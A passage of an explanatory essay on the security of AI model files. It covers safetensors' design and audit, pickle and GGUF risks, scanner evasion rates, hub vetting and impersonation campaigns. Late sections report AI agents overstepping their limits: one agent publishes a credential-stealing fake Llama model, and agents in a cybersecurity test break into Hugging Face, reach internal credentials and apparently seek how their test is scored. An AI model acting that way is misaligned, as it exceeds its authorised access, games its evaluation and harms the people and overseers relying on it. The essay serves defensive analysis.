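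Herley's rule can include this harm, because he added up costs and benefits over the whole population. Harm to others is part of *H*, which is still multiplied by the small chance that the file is malicious. For the teacher, the total harm would have to reach $790,000 to justify checking at the rate for all repositories, or about $55,000 at the rate for GGUF files. One laptop will seldom do that much damage. A developer whose application has 1,000 users reaches the higher figure if a malicious model costs each of them $800. The developer should therefore check even if the teacher shouldn't, but bears only part of the loss and may ignore the rest when deciding.

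### Cheaper checks, or someone else's

Herley noted that his paper did not encourage users to ignore security advice. He wanted experts to offer users a better trade-off, partly by aiming advice at the people most at risk. Redmiles and colleagues illustrated the benefit of targeting with a thought experiment about workers on Amazon's platform for small online tasks. Using arbitrary risk figures, they calculated that requiring everyone to use the safer login would produce a net loss of $126 per 1,000 workers, while requiring it only for workers whose expected benefit exceeded the cost would produce a gain of $96. A hub could similarly show a warning beside uncensored models from new accounts without interrupting the teacher.

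For most other downloads, a five-minute check isn't worthwhile, however the advice is worded. To be worthwhile, the check has to take less than two seconds of the user's time at the rate for all repositories, or less than half a minute at the rate for GGUF files, which is possible only if software does nearly all of the checking.

The other way to reduce the burden of checking is to share it. Ali and Case's tool takes a median of 12.3 seconds of computer time per model and needs to be run only once for each version of a file, though it missed three of the eight malicious models in their sample of 10,000. Even a five-minute check by a person, if it works, is worthwhile at the lowest rate in the table once about 160 people rely on the result.

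## The view that a trusted program should make any model file safe to open

If the program that opens a file also checks it, the user spends no time on the check. People already rely on this with photographs. They open pictures from strangers without comparing checksums, because the image viewer doesn't let the file take control of the computer. On this view, anyone should likewise be able to open any model file, even one made by an attacker, without the computer running the attacker's instructions.

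The argument has four premises. People will open files they haven't checked, and Herley's calculation suggests that they are often right to. They want numbers from a model file. A format that can hold only numbers is simple enough for a program to check completely before using any of them. Since everyone can use the same loader, experts can audit it once for everyone. If all four premises are true, the loader should be responsible for load safety, but the argument doesn't cover behavioural safety.

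The makers of safetensors took this view. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, which documents the format, defines safety as whether someone can use "a file randomly downloaded" and expect it not to run arbitrary code. This definition doesn't require the user to check the file first. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that backed the format, explained in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* why warnings about pickle weren't enough. It said that security specialists knew about pickle's dangers but the wider machine-learning community mostly didn't. Hugging Face was already inspecting pickle files, but "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files".

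### Why a simple format is easier to check

The third premise is supported by a theory called language-theoretic security. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed that programmers treat all the inputs a program should accept as a language with its own grammar. Before doing anything else, the code that reads the input should accept whatever fits the grammar and reject everything else.

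Some input languages are easy to check. If every message has the same fixed layout, a program can check one with a small, fixed amount of memory. If items can sit inside other items, as in JSON, the program also has to track how deeply they are nested. Other input languages are as powerful as a full programming language. To decide whether an input in one of these is harmless, the checker would have to predict what a program will do, and mathematicians have proved that no method can do this for every program. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that a system whose inputs are too complex to parse "cannot in practice be made secure", however many checks its programmers add.

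Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), who belong to the same school of thought, argue in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* that every input is in effect a program for the code that reads it. This complicates the comparison with photographs, because it applies even to media files, which look like the most inert kind of data. A picture's contents determine how much memory the code reserves, what it copies and which steps it takes next. If the code has a mistake, a carefully constructed picture can take control of it.

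In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in the library that web browsers used to decode WebP, a common image format. Browser makers fixed the library and sent out updates, which protected users without requiring them to inspect their images or even know about the flaw. Images are safe to open only because somebody maintains the software that opens them, and a trusted model loader would need the same maintenance.

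Bratus and colleagues want file formats simple enough that programmers can work out everything a file could make their program do. They object to leaving the danger in a design and then blaming users, "that is to say, victims". They also warn about two programs reading the same file differently. On Android phones, the code that checked an app's signature once read the package differently from the code that installed the app, so a phone could install unsigned content from a package that had passed the check.

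### Safetensors byte by byte

A safetensors file consists of a length, a description and the numbers. Suppose a file holds one array named "test", with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and stores each number as a 32-bit whole number. The file is 84 bytes long.

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The description is 60 bytes long |
| 9–68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The array's name, number type, shape and position |
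| 69–84 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | The four numbers, row by row, in four bytes each |

The description is in JSON. "I32" stands for 32-bit integers, and the offsets mean that the array starts at byte 0 of the section that holds the numbers and ends just before byte 16. The tests in the loader's source code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, include a file with this layout, but its four numbers are all zeros. When the current version saves such a file, it adds four spaces to the description to make its length a multiple of eight, so the file grows to 88 bytes.

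Real models use the same layout on a larger scale. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from GPT-2, an early language model, for an array of 768 numbers of 32 bits (four bytes) each, so its offsets are 3,072 bytes apart. Because the description comes first, a program can fetch it from a website and show what a model contains without downloading the weights.

The loader checks the file before it returns any numbers. It reads the description's length from the first eight bytes and rejects the file if the description would exceed 100 million bytes or run past the end of the file. It then reads the description, which must give each array one of 20 listed types, from true-or-false values to 64-bit numbers. No type exists for a function, a file name or a command, so an author has no way to make the loader produce one.

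The loader then checks the offsets. The first array must start at byte 0, and each later one must start exactly where the previous one ended. One test uses ten arrays that all point to the same 16 bytes, a trick that could make a small file fill far more memory than its own size, and the loader has to reject it. The loader also calculates each array's size from its shape. Here, 2 × 2 × 32 bits is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. Finally, it adds 8, 60 and 16 and compares the total with the file's actual length. It rejects the file if two bytes are missing or if anything follows the last number.

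All these checks concern structure, so the numbers can have any value, including infinity. The description can also contain free text under a reserved name. The loader passes this text on without acting on it, so other programs have to handle it safely.

The loader does not enforce the documented rule that a description must begin with a curly bracket. The programmers left the check switched off and wrote in a comment that they would enable it in version 0.4.0, but the same file already mentions version 0.6.0. The loader therefore accepts a description that starts with a space. This is harmless by itself, but a loader written strictly from the documentation would refuse the same file.

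### The 2023 audit

In March 2023 EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library, and two consultants spent a week on it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

The most notable finding was that anyone could append a second file to a safetensors file, because the loader at the time checked that the arrays followed one another but not that the last one ended where the file did. Programs that read certain formats, including ZIP, accept files that begin with other data, and Keras, another machine-learning framework, stores its models in ZIP archives. An attacker could therefore build a single file that one program opened as a harmless safetensors model and another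 opened as a malicious Keras model. A company might test the harmless model and deploy the malicious one. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with anything after the last array, and Trail of Bits confirmed the fix that April.

Another finding was that the loader's size calculations could overflow. It stored sizes in 64 bits, and a result too large for 64 bits wraps round to start again from zero. Suppose a file gives its array's shape as 2 by 9,223,372,036,854,775,810. The true number of elements is 2<sup>64</sup> + 4, which wraps round to 4, so the old loader would have calculated that the array needed 16 bytes and accepted the file. A program that later used the array could then try to read far beyond the end of the data. In some programming languages that can expose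 or corrupt memory. The library is written in Rust, which stops the program instead, so an attacker could have caused a crash but probably nothing worse. The loader now refuses any file whose sizes overflow.

Both flaws arose because a safetensors file indicates its size in several ways (the length of the description, the shapes, the offsets and the size of the file itself), and all of them have to agree. Bratus and colleagues had identified formats with many length fields as a notorious source of exploitable mistakes. Although safetensors holds little except numbers, it still isn't as simple as the theory recommends.

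The auditors also questioned whether everyone uses the same loader. JSON's rules don't specify what to do if a name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a file, but Python's own JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two independently written loaders could therefore load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face amended its documentation to forbid duplicate names, and noted, "Not all parsers may respect this."

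Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that a future version replace JSON with a binary layout defined precisely enough for tools to generate loaders automatically. They also wanted each file to begin with a fixed marker and a version number, which would make it harder to pass off as another format. The current format has none of these features. Sassaman and colleagues had called JSON close to ideal for exchanging nested data, but the audit suggests that a simple grammar helps less if programmers disagree about the details.

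An audit of one loader can't show how other loaders behave, and it can't protect people while they convert old models to the safe format, safetensors. The conversion script opened old models with pickle's ordinary, unrestricted loading, so a malicious model could take over the computer that converted it. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt, so users still had to decide whether to proceed.

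EleutherAI conceded that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Two weeks is a short time for an audit, but the auditors had little code to read. The library has about 400 lines, according to Hugging Face's documentation, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data. The library has since grown, and its main source file now has nearly 900 lines, including comments but not tests. It also handles numbers smaller than a byte, which the audited version did not. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced further work, such as loading arrays directly onto graphics processors. Somebody will have to examine these additions too for the audit to keep its value.

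People who don't check files are also unlikely to choose a format for its safety, but safetensors gave them another reason to use it, which was faster loading. It can load only the part of a model that a given processor needs, and this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, so many people now get its protection without asking for it.

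### How much other formats can express

The safety of loading a file depends more on what the file can access on the computer than on how complicated its calculations can be. Pickle's instructions are simpler than a chat template's, but pickle is more dangerous because a template can only produce text. Complicated formats do, however, give their loaders more ways to fail.

Hugging Face's documentation compares ten formats in what its author calls a "very personal and probably biased view". It marks two as unsafe, pickle and the PaddlePaddle framework's format, and these are also the only two it marks as fully able to carry custom code. People used pickle partly because it could save almost anything, which safetensors can't do.

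ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores a model's design as well as its weights. It describes the design as a network of operations, such as multiplying two arrays. The operations come from a published list, and the runtime already contains the code for each. The list includes loops and conditions, so an ONNX file is a kind of program, but the standard operations only calculate with arrays. None of them deletes documents or opens a network connection. Sharma recommends ONNX alongside safetensors for anyone who wants to stop using pickle altogether.

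A GGUF file holds settings and a chat template as well as the weights. According to Düzgün, runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run the template in a restricted engine with no Python behind it, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system through a template don't work there. GGUF loaders are more tolerant than the safetensors loader, because they read the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore anything after the last array. In November 2026, Düzgün caught attackers using this gap to hide a Windows program behind the weights, though opening the file didn't start it. Trail of Bits had found the same gap in safetensors three years earlier.

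When the weights are stored as safetensors, the template still comes in a neighbouring file. This weakens the second premise, because a chatbot needs more than its weights, and the programs that read the other files have to be safe too.

PyTorch's developers restricted pickle instead of replacing it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default let a pickle file's instructions call only functions on an approved list. Many old files still open without conversion. But this is safe only if the loader interprets pickle's instructions correctly and the listed functions are harmless in any combination. Sharma's slides include a 2026 flaw that let a file run code despite the restriction, and a developer can turn the restriction off with a single setting. PickleBall, a research tool, is meant to improve on a common list by generating a separate one for each library.

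Mozilla's llamafile, introduced in 2023, instead packs llama.cpp and a model's weights into one executable, which runs on Windows, macOS or Linux without installation. That would suit the teacher, who would have only one thing to download. But whoever builds the file controls the program as well as the model, so she couldn't rely on an independent loader for protection. Opening a stranger's llamafile is as risky as running a stranger's installer. She could instead get the llamafile program from Mozilla, without a model inside, and use it to open GGUF files, which would put her in much the same position as with LM Studio.

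| Format | What an author can put in it | What safe opening depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers, with names and notes | A small loader that checks the file's structure |
| ONNX | Arrays and a network of listed operations | Sound code for every operation on the list |
| GGUF | Arrays, settings and a script that produces text | A sound loader and a restricted template engine |
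| Pickle, with PyTorch's restriction | Arrays and calls to approved functions | A harmless list and a sound loader, with the restriction left on |
| Pickle, unrestricted | Calls to any function on the computer | The author's honesty |
| Llamafile with a model inside | Any program | The author's honesty |

### New designs that need new code

Some new model designs work only with the trust_remote_code option on. The model's author then supplies part of the loader, so the trusted program no longer controls whether the file is safe to open. Bratus and colleagues criticised a similar arrangement in documents, where people have to run scripts before they can begin to judge where a document came from.

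A library's developers can review the code for a new model design and add it to the library, so that every user gets the same reviewed version. Until they find time to do this, anyone who wants the model must wait or run the model author's code. ONNX avoids the wait if the new design only combines operations already on its list, but not if it needs an operation that nobody has written yet. Developers who can't wait for the library can run the author's code isolated from their own documents.

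The objection rarely matters, since Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in fewer than one in fifty Hugging Face repositories, although a few of those were very popular. The trusted-program view can still hold in these cases if new code is kept separate from the weights and off by default, so that people who need it must choose to turn it on. The teacher never has to make that choice, but she may have to wait longer than a developer for a new kind of model, because the copy of llama.cpp inside LM Studio can open only the model designs it has code for.

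### Trusting the program that opens the file

The runtime is also a download, and a tampered one can do harm even if the model file is not malicious. The best-known treatment of this problem is "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture published in 1984 by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. As Spinellis (2003) recounts in *Reflections on trusting trust revisited*, Thompson described how someone could modify a compiler, the program that translates source code written by people into instructions a computer can run.

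Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling the program that checks passwords at login, and added a secret password that always worked. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second trick, which detected when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and inserted both tricks into the result. He could then delete the tricks from the source code, and every compiler that people built with the tampered one would still contain them. Bratus and colleagues quote Thompson's conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

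An audit of a runtime's source code therefore protects the teacher only if somebody built her copy from that code with tools that hadn't been tampered with. The audit also has to cover the other software the runtime relies on, because "one trusted program" is usually a collection of programs by different people. The 2023 audit found that safetensors' Python package didn't specify minimum versions for most of the libraries it worked with. One was PaddlePaddle, and every version except the latest had a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code. Hugging Face has since fixed the version requirements.

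Few attackers need anything as subtle as Thompson's compiler, because they can offer people a fake installer. In June 2025 the security firm Kaspersky described a fake DeepSeek website, promoted through Google advertisements, that offered to install Ollama or LM Studio. Whichever the visitor chose, the installer also added malware that sent the browser's traffic through the attackers' server. The JDownloader attack of May 2026 didn't require a fake website.

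Defenders of the trusted-program view can reply that one well-known program is much easier to check than millions of files. The teacher needs only one runtime. Spending five minutes to confirm that her installer is genuine costs her $1.21, the same as checking one model, but if she opens 50 models with the program, that comes to about 2.4 cents per model. She also learns more from the check, because the program has a well-known maker whose name she can look for in the signature. Once she has a genuine copy, the program can verify its own updates, as JDownloader does.

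Specialists can do the harder checking for users. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a way to detect Thompson's attack. The checker rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source code using a second, unrelated compiler, then compares the result with the original. If the two are identical, a hidden trick could survive only if both compilers contained it. One specialist can run this check and publish the result for everyone.

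Relying on one program concentrates the risk. A malicious model harms only the people who download it, whereas an attacker who got into LM Studio's update system could reach everyone who uses the program. But people who check every model file face that danger too, because they also need a program to open the files. They already have to trust that program's makers to be honest. Under the trusted-program view, they must also trust the makers to be careful, because a mistake in the loader can let a malicious file take over the computer.

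## The view that platforms should vet models before anyone downloads them

On this view, the hub should check model files once, for everyone, because it receives every file before any user does and has information about the uploader. A loader can check only the file it is given, so it can't take into account that the uploader's account is a day old or has created a dozen empty repositories.

App stores already work this way. Apple reviews apps before they appear in the App Store, and if it later removes one, nobody else can install it from there. A model hub can employ specialists whom an individual user, such as a teacher running LM Studio, couldn't hire, and removing one file protects everyone who hasn't yet downloaded it. The hub can also examine the custom Python code that comes with some new model designs, which a trusted loader can't make safe.

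Vetting is cheap when a platform checks each model once for all its users. At the median speed of Ali and Case's tool, 12.3 seconds per model, 100 computers could check all 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan in under five days. If a person spent five minutes on each, the job would take about 273,000 hours, or a year's work for 136 people. That would cost about $4 million at Herley's $14.50 an hour, although people with the right skills would cost several times as much.

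### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face scans every file users upload, but it makes new files available before the scans finish. Its documentation describes two scans. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which catches many ordinary malicious files but not attacks through pickle. The other reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions and modules the file would import. Hugging Face shows this list beside the file and highlights any imports that look suspicious. It maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis.

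*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that uploads now also go through three outside services. Two are model scanners from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog, and the third is VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus programs on the same file. When its scanner was added in 2025, JFrog said that the scanner produced 96 percent fewer false alarms, and argued that constant false alarms make security teams start ignoring real threats.

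Each scanner gives its own verdict. "No issue" means only that the scanner found nothing it looks for. "Suspicious" is a vague label. For example, a report by the security firm Palo Alto Networks applies it to a small copy of the language model Qwen because the file may run code while it loads. A reader can't tell from the label whether the code is an attack or just an unusual way of saving a model.

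A platform may also flag a model as unsafe without blocking its download. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* noted that users could still download and run models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe, at their own risk.

Scan results can also come too late. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had been on the hub for three days in March and had 108 downloads. Some scanners had reported "No issue", and the others had not yet scanned it. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, so a simple size check would have caught it.

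### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

A scanner that reads a pickle file's imports needs a way to identify the dangerous ones. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) compare the two obvious methods, a list of forbidden functions and a list of permitted ones.

A forbidden list contains functions that a legitimate model should never need, such as Python's "exec", which runs text as code. Python has only a few functions this blatant, but its many libraries contain others that can run commands as part of some other job, and a pickle file can call those instead. The scanner passes any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues found 133 such functions that an attacker could use.

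A permitted list has the opposite problem. The scanner flags every function that isn't on the list, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure one. But it also flags harmless functions that a framework needs and the list's maintainers haven't added. Frameworks have different needs and keep changing, so no single list suits them all for long. A short list produces many false alarms, and someone has to make sure that an attacker can't misuse each function added to reduce them.

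Hugging Face's import scan uses both kinds of list. If a function is on neither, the hub leaves the decision to the user, so users still have to judge the hard cases that vetting was supposed to spare them. Liu and colleagues object that users often don't know enough about security to do this.

### How many attacks the scanners miss

Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on four scanners. The scanners missed nearly all of the 133 functions, and even the best missed 89 percent. The researchers also found 22 routes by which five popular software libraries can end up opening a pickle file, 19 of which no scanner covered.

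They reported the flaws to the scanners' makers, but repairs have been slow. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues tested the latest version of PickleScan, an open-source scanner, on 57 of the earlier study's malicious models, and it detected seven.

Pradhan and colleagues also built 3,000 malicious models, 1,000 for each of three new types of attack, and collected 3,000 harmless ones from Hugging Face. They ran all 6,000 through five freely available tools. For comparison, they used 85 malicious models that other researchers had found on Hugging Face.

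| Tool | How it decides | New attacks detected (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) | Older attacks detected (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 3,000 | 2,834 | 85 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Permitted list | 2,039 | 54 | 85 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 | 63 |

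On average, the tools missed 48.5 percent of the new attacks and 63 percent of the hardest type, but their results varied widely. The two tools that use forbidden lists caught nearly every older attack and none of the new ones. Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged 94 percent of the harmless models, so its warnings do little to distinguish malicious models from harmless ones.

These figures don't show what share of real attacks gets through. The researchers designed their models to evade scanners, whereas most real attackers so far have used cruder methods, as the last column suggests. Every attack also required the victim to follow instructions on the model's page and add extra software or an extra file. Two of the three types also required turning off PyTorch's restriction. The false-alarm figures may be too low for some tools, because the researchers counted models as harmless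 only if Hugging Face's own scanners hadn't flagged them.

The researchers tested Hugging Face itself with only a few uploads, since uploading thousands of malicious models would have been dangerous. Of the hub's five scanners, only the import scan marked any of the attacks as suspicious, and it caught two of the three types. GitHub, which also hosts models, and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, had no scanners for model files.

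False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 malicious files among 77,974. If PyTorch's restriction flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless files, as it did in Pradhan's test, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms in a collection that size. Fickling would raise about 74,000. Users could do little with a warning that is wrong so often, but a hub's staff could spend five minutes on each of 1,400 files and finish in under 120 hours. Imperfect scanners are therefore much more useful to a hub with human reviewers than to a user downloading a file.

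### Two campaigns from autumn 2026

In September 2026, somebody began uploading fake versions of the small Qwen2 models that developers use for testing. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The most popular repository, "qwen2-tiny", contained no model. If a user loaded it with trust_remote_code on, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the program as part of Linux and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

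Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After Pluto complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads. Hugging Face had blocked it by 31 October, but a copy under another account was still available then. Antipov gives no upload date for qwen2-tiny, so it may have been up for anywhere from a few days to nearly two months.

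Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag the attack. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful code was an ordinary Python script. The number of victims is unclear. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests most downloads led to little mining.

JFrog's case, in which an AI agent published a password-stealing program as a version of Llama, ended much sooner. The agent uploaded the fake Llama on 24 November, with malicious code in both Python and pickle files, and then tested it on its own machine. The program sent what it stole to a Hugging Face repository, so the test published the agent's own keys and database password.

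Five hours after its first upload, the account posted a fake version of Mistral with no weights, so the pickle scanners had nothing to examine. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for the model. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the agent.

Both campaigns relied on Python code that runs only if the user allows it, and a hub could review such code before publishing it. Even if each of the 36,697 repositories with custom code that Siddiq and colleagues counted took an hour to review, 18 people could review them all in about a year. After that, they would need to review only new and changed code. A reviewer could still miss a well-hidden attack, but a script that installs a mining program under a false name would be easier to spot.

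### Copied names and false popularity

Most people choose a model by its name and popularity, which they see on the hub's own pages. The fake OpenAI model of May 2026 exploited both. Its uploader called the account "Open-OSS" and, according to HiddenLayer, copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word. The inflated download count then put the malware on Hugging Face's trending list, where more people saw it.

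Attackers have posed as companies outside the AI industry too. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts that used the names of well-known organisations, including the retailer Alshaya Group. A model from one of these accounts would have sent settings from the victim's computer, which can include passwords for other services, to the attacker. Protect AI's scanner detected the harmful code, but Hugging Face's scan at the time did not. Hugging Face has since added a scanner from Protect AI.

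An attacker can sometimes take over the name of a real model. A model's address on Hugging Face combines the account name and the model name. If a company deletes its account or transfers a model elsewhere, an attacker may be able to register the old account name and recreate the address. Programs that still use that address would then download the attacker's model. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported this problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but said it remained a threat to any organisation that fetches models by name alone. A program that also specifies a fixed revision should fail instead of loading the attacker's model.

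A similar mix-up can happen without an abandoned account. The Transformers command that loads a model accepts either a folder on the developer's computer or the name of a model on the hub. If the folder is missing, the command may load a stranger's model with the same name from the hub. Checkmarx, another security firm, found popular code samples from large technology companies that could run malicious code this way.

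Users can do little about most of this, but a hub could prevent much of it without inspecting any files. It could permanently retire abandoned names, reserve the names of well-known organisations, and warn about accounts whose names or descriptions closely match those of established ones. It could also keep new accounts off the trending list until someone has reviewed them.

Limits on new accounts would also help against high-volume attacks. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories to promote fake cheats for computer games. Spaces are small web applications that users host on Hugging Face. At least one of the installers contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. Scanning model files wouldn't have stopped this campaign, because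 it lured users with web pages.

### When someone breaks into the hub

If everyone relies on one hub, an attacker who takes control of it can reach everyone. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that over a weekend they uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets, and gained wider access. They reached some of the company's internal databases and its services' credentials. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two ways the agents got in and how they then moved between internal systems.

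One problem with having hubs vet everything is that it exposes them to attack. A hub has to open an upload to inspect it, so any mistake in the software that opens it gives attackers a way in. Bratus and colleagues warn that every input is in effect a program for the code that reads it, and this applies to the hub as much as to the teacher's laptop. A hub that vets files needs to open them on isolated machines that hold no valuable credentials.

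Internal databases and service credentials are not model files, and the agents don't seem to have wanted the models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. But the stolen material did leave the company. HiddenLayer later found Hugging Face's internal configuration and credentials for several services in public repositories.

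An intruder who could change a hub's stored files could replace a popular model, and one who also controlled the scanning system could mark the replacement as clean. Users who relied on the hub would see nothing wrong, but they could still detect the change if they checked the publisher's signature. Vetting by the hub therefore works better alongside signatures than in place of them.

### The power to refuse a model

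A hub that can block malware can also block other content. Hugging Face's content policy already restricts what people may publish, and Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left many other "uncensored" models in place. Some people in the security industry consider such models dangerous, but many hobbyists want a model that doesn't refuse their requests. If every upload needed approval, the hub would have to decide for all its users whether to allow these models.

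The hub's ownership makes this more worrying. Stokel-Walker also notes that NVIDIA, which publishes its own models, bought Hugging Face. If the hub vetted models, NVIDIA would decide whether and when its competitors' models appeared. Even if it behaved fairly, a small publisher whose model spent a week in the queue would have trouble confirming that.

Defenders of vetting can answer that checking for malware requires much less power than judging what a model is for. Outside experts can verify whether a file secretly runs a command. An uncensored model may be unwelcome, but it doesn't attack the person who opens it. A hub could limit compulsory vetting to impersonation and whether files are safe to load, give a reason for every refusal, and let publishers appeal. These limits would reduce the risk of overreach but not remove it, because the company could still widen its rules later.

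Vetting could also damage open publishing. Hobbyists often release a converted or modified model within hours of the original, and some publish under pseudonyms. Requiring proof of identity or a long wait would drive many of them away, while large companies would have the resources to comply.

Most of these publishers wouldn't have to wait, however. A hub could publish a valid safetensors file immediately, whoever uploaded it, and hold only pickle files and custom code for review. This would give publishers in a hurry a reason to choose the safer format. The review should also cover established accounts, because attackers hijack them too. The Next Web reports that in 2026 attackers took over a software package from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes, and one for PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning tool, for 42 minutes. If the sites that distributed those packages had held each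 new version for a few hours while scanners and reviewers examined it, they might have stopped both attacks before anyone installed the malware. This delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so reviewers would need a way to release those quickly.

Strict rules at one hub may push people to another with fewer checks, or to a file-sharing site like Pirate Face, which has none. Malicious files removed from one hub can already remain available on another. After Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF repositories of November 2026, KIberblick found a copy of one of the files, with the same checksum, still available from Ollama's model library, where its page showed 173 downloads. If hubs shared the checksums of the files they remove, each could block exact copies automatically, though an attacker could get around this by changing a single byte.

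## Whether ordinary users check the programs they download

If a hub's scanners miss a malicious file, only the person who downloads it can still stop it. Researchers have tested how people handle this risk with ordinary programs, which people have been downloading for much longer than AI models. If anything, people should be more careful with programs than with model files, because a program will obviously do something when it opens.

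### An hour's access for a cent

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, measured how little an attacker would have to pay people to run an unknown program. In September 2010 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small online jobs, inviting workers to "get paid to do nothing". Workers who accepted were asked to download a program from the "CMU Distributed Computing Project", run it for an hour, and send in the code that appeared at the end. The researchers had invented the project and didn't tell workers what the program did. It ran a timer and reported details of the computer, such as its version of Windows and the names of the other programs running.

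The researchers reposted the task every week for five weeks and raised the payment each time. Nobody could collect it twice.

| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it | Share of downloaders who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% | 45% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% | 44% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% | 38% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% | 58% |
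| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% | 64% |
| All | 2,854 | 1,714 | 965 | 34% | 56% |

Of the 738 people who downloaded the program under the dollar offer, 64 percent ran it. They made up 43 percent of the 1,105 people who saw the offer. Both percentages are minimums, because the researchers counted only computers that reported back, and some firewalls may have blocked the report. The other 57 percent weren't necessarily being cautious, since some may not have wanted the job.

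About a fifth of the people who saw the offer ran the unknown program, whether the payment was one cent or ten. More people ran it for 50 cents or a dollar, and those who did were more cautious. They rated the danger of running programs from Mechanical Turk at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 among those who had accepted ten cents or less, and they were more likely to have an up-to-date copy of Windows. Of the 513 people who answered a survey after running the program, about 70 percent understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous.

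People who ran the program could have protected themselves by using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates programs from the real one. The researchers detected at least 17 people who did, or 1.8 percent of those who ran the program. Even they may not have done so as a precaution, because Mac and Linux users also need a virtual machine to run Windows programs.

Half of the downloaded copies asked for administrator access, which gives a program control over the whole computer. Windows Vista and Windows 7 show a warning before granting it. Christin and colleagues found no measurable difference between people who received this version and people who didn't. Some people may have switched the warning off, which the researchers didn't check. Windows also shows the warning for harmless programs that ask for the same access, so it gave people little reason to suspect this one.

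### Paid workers and a university's name

People on Mechanical Turk earn money by following strangers' instructions, so they may be unusually willing to run a stranger's program. Christin and colleagues reply that the platform's workers resemble internet users worldwide, and that an earlier comparison found their survey answers at least as good as those a market research firm collected. But the kind of work they were offered may also have affected their willingness. The researchers note that an hour of doing nothing looks attractive beside jobs such as transcribing recordings, a comparison that a person at home doesn't make.

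But a person at home usually wants the program, which may be a stronger motive than a dollar. In a laboratory study by Good and colleagues, which the paper cites, participants overwhelmingly chose to install file-sharing and desktop software that came with spyware. Most regretted it only after the researchers explained much more explicitly what they had agreed to.

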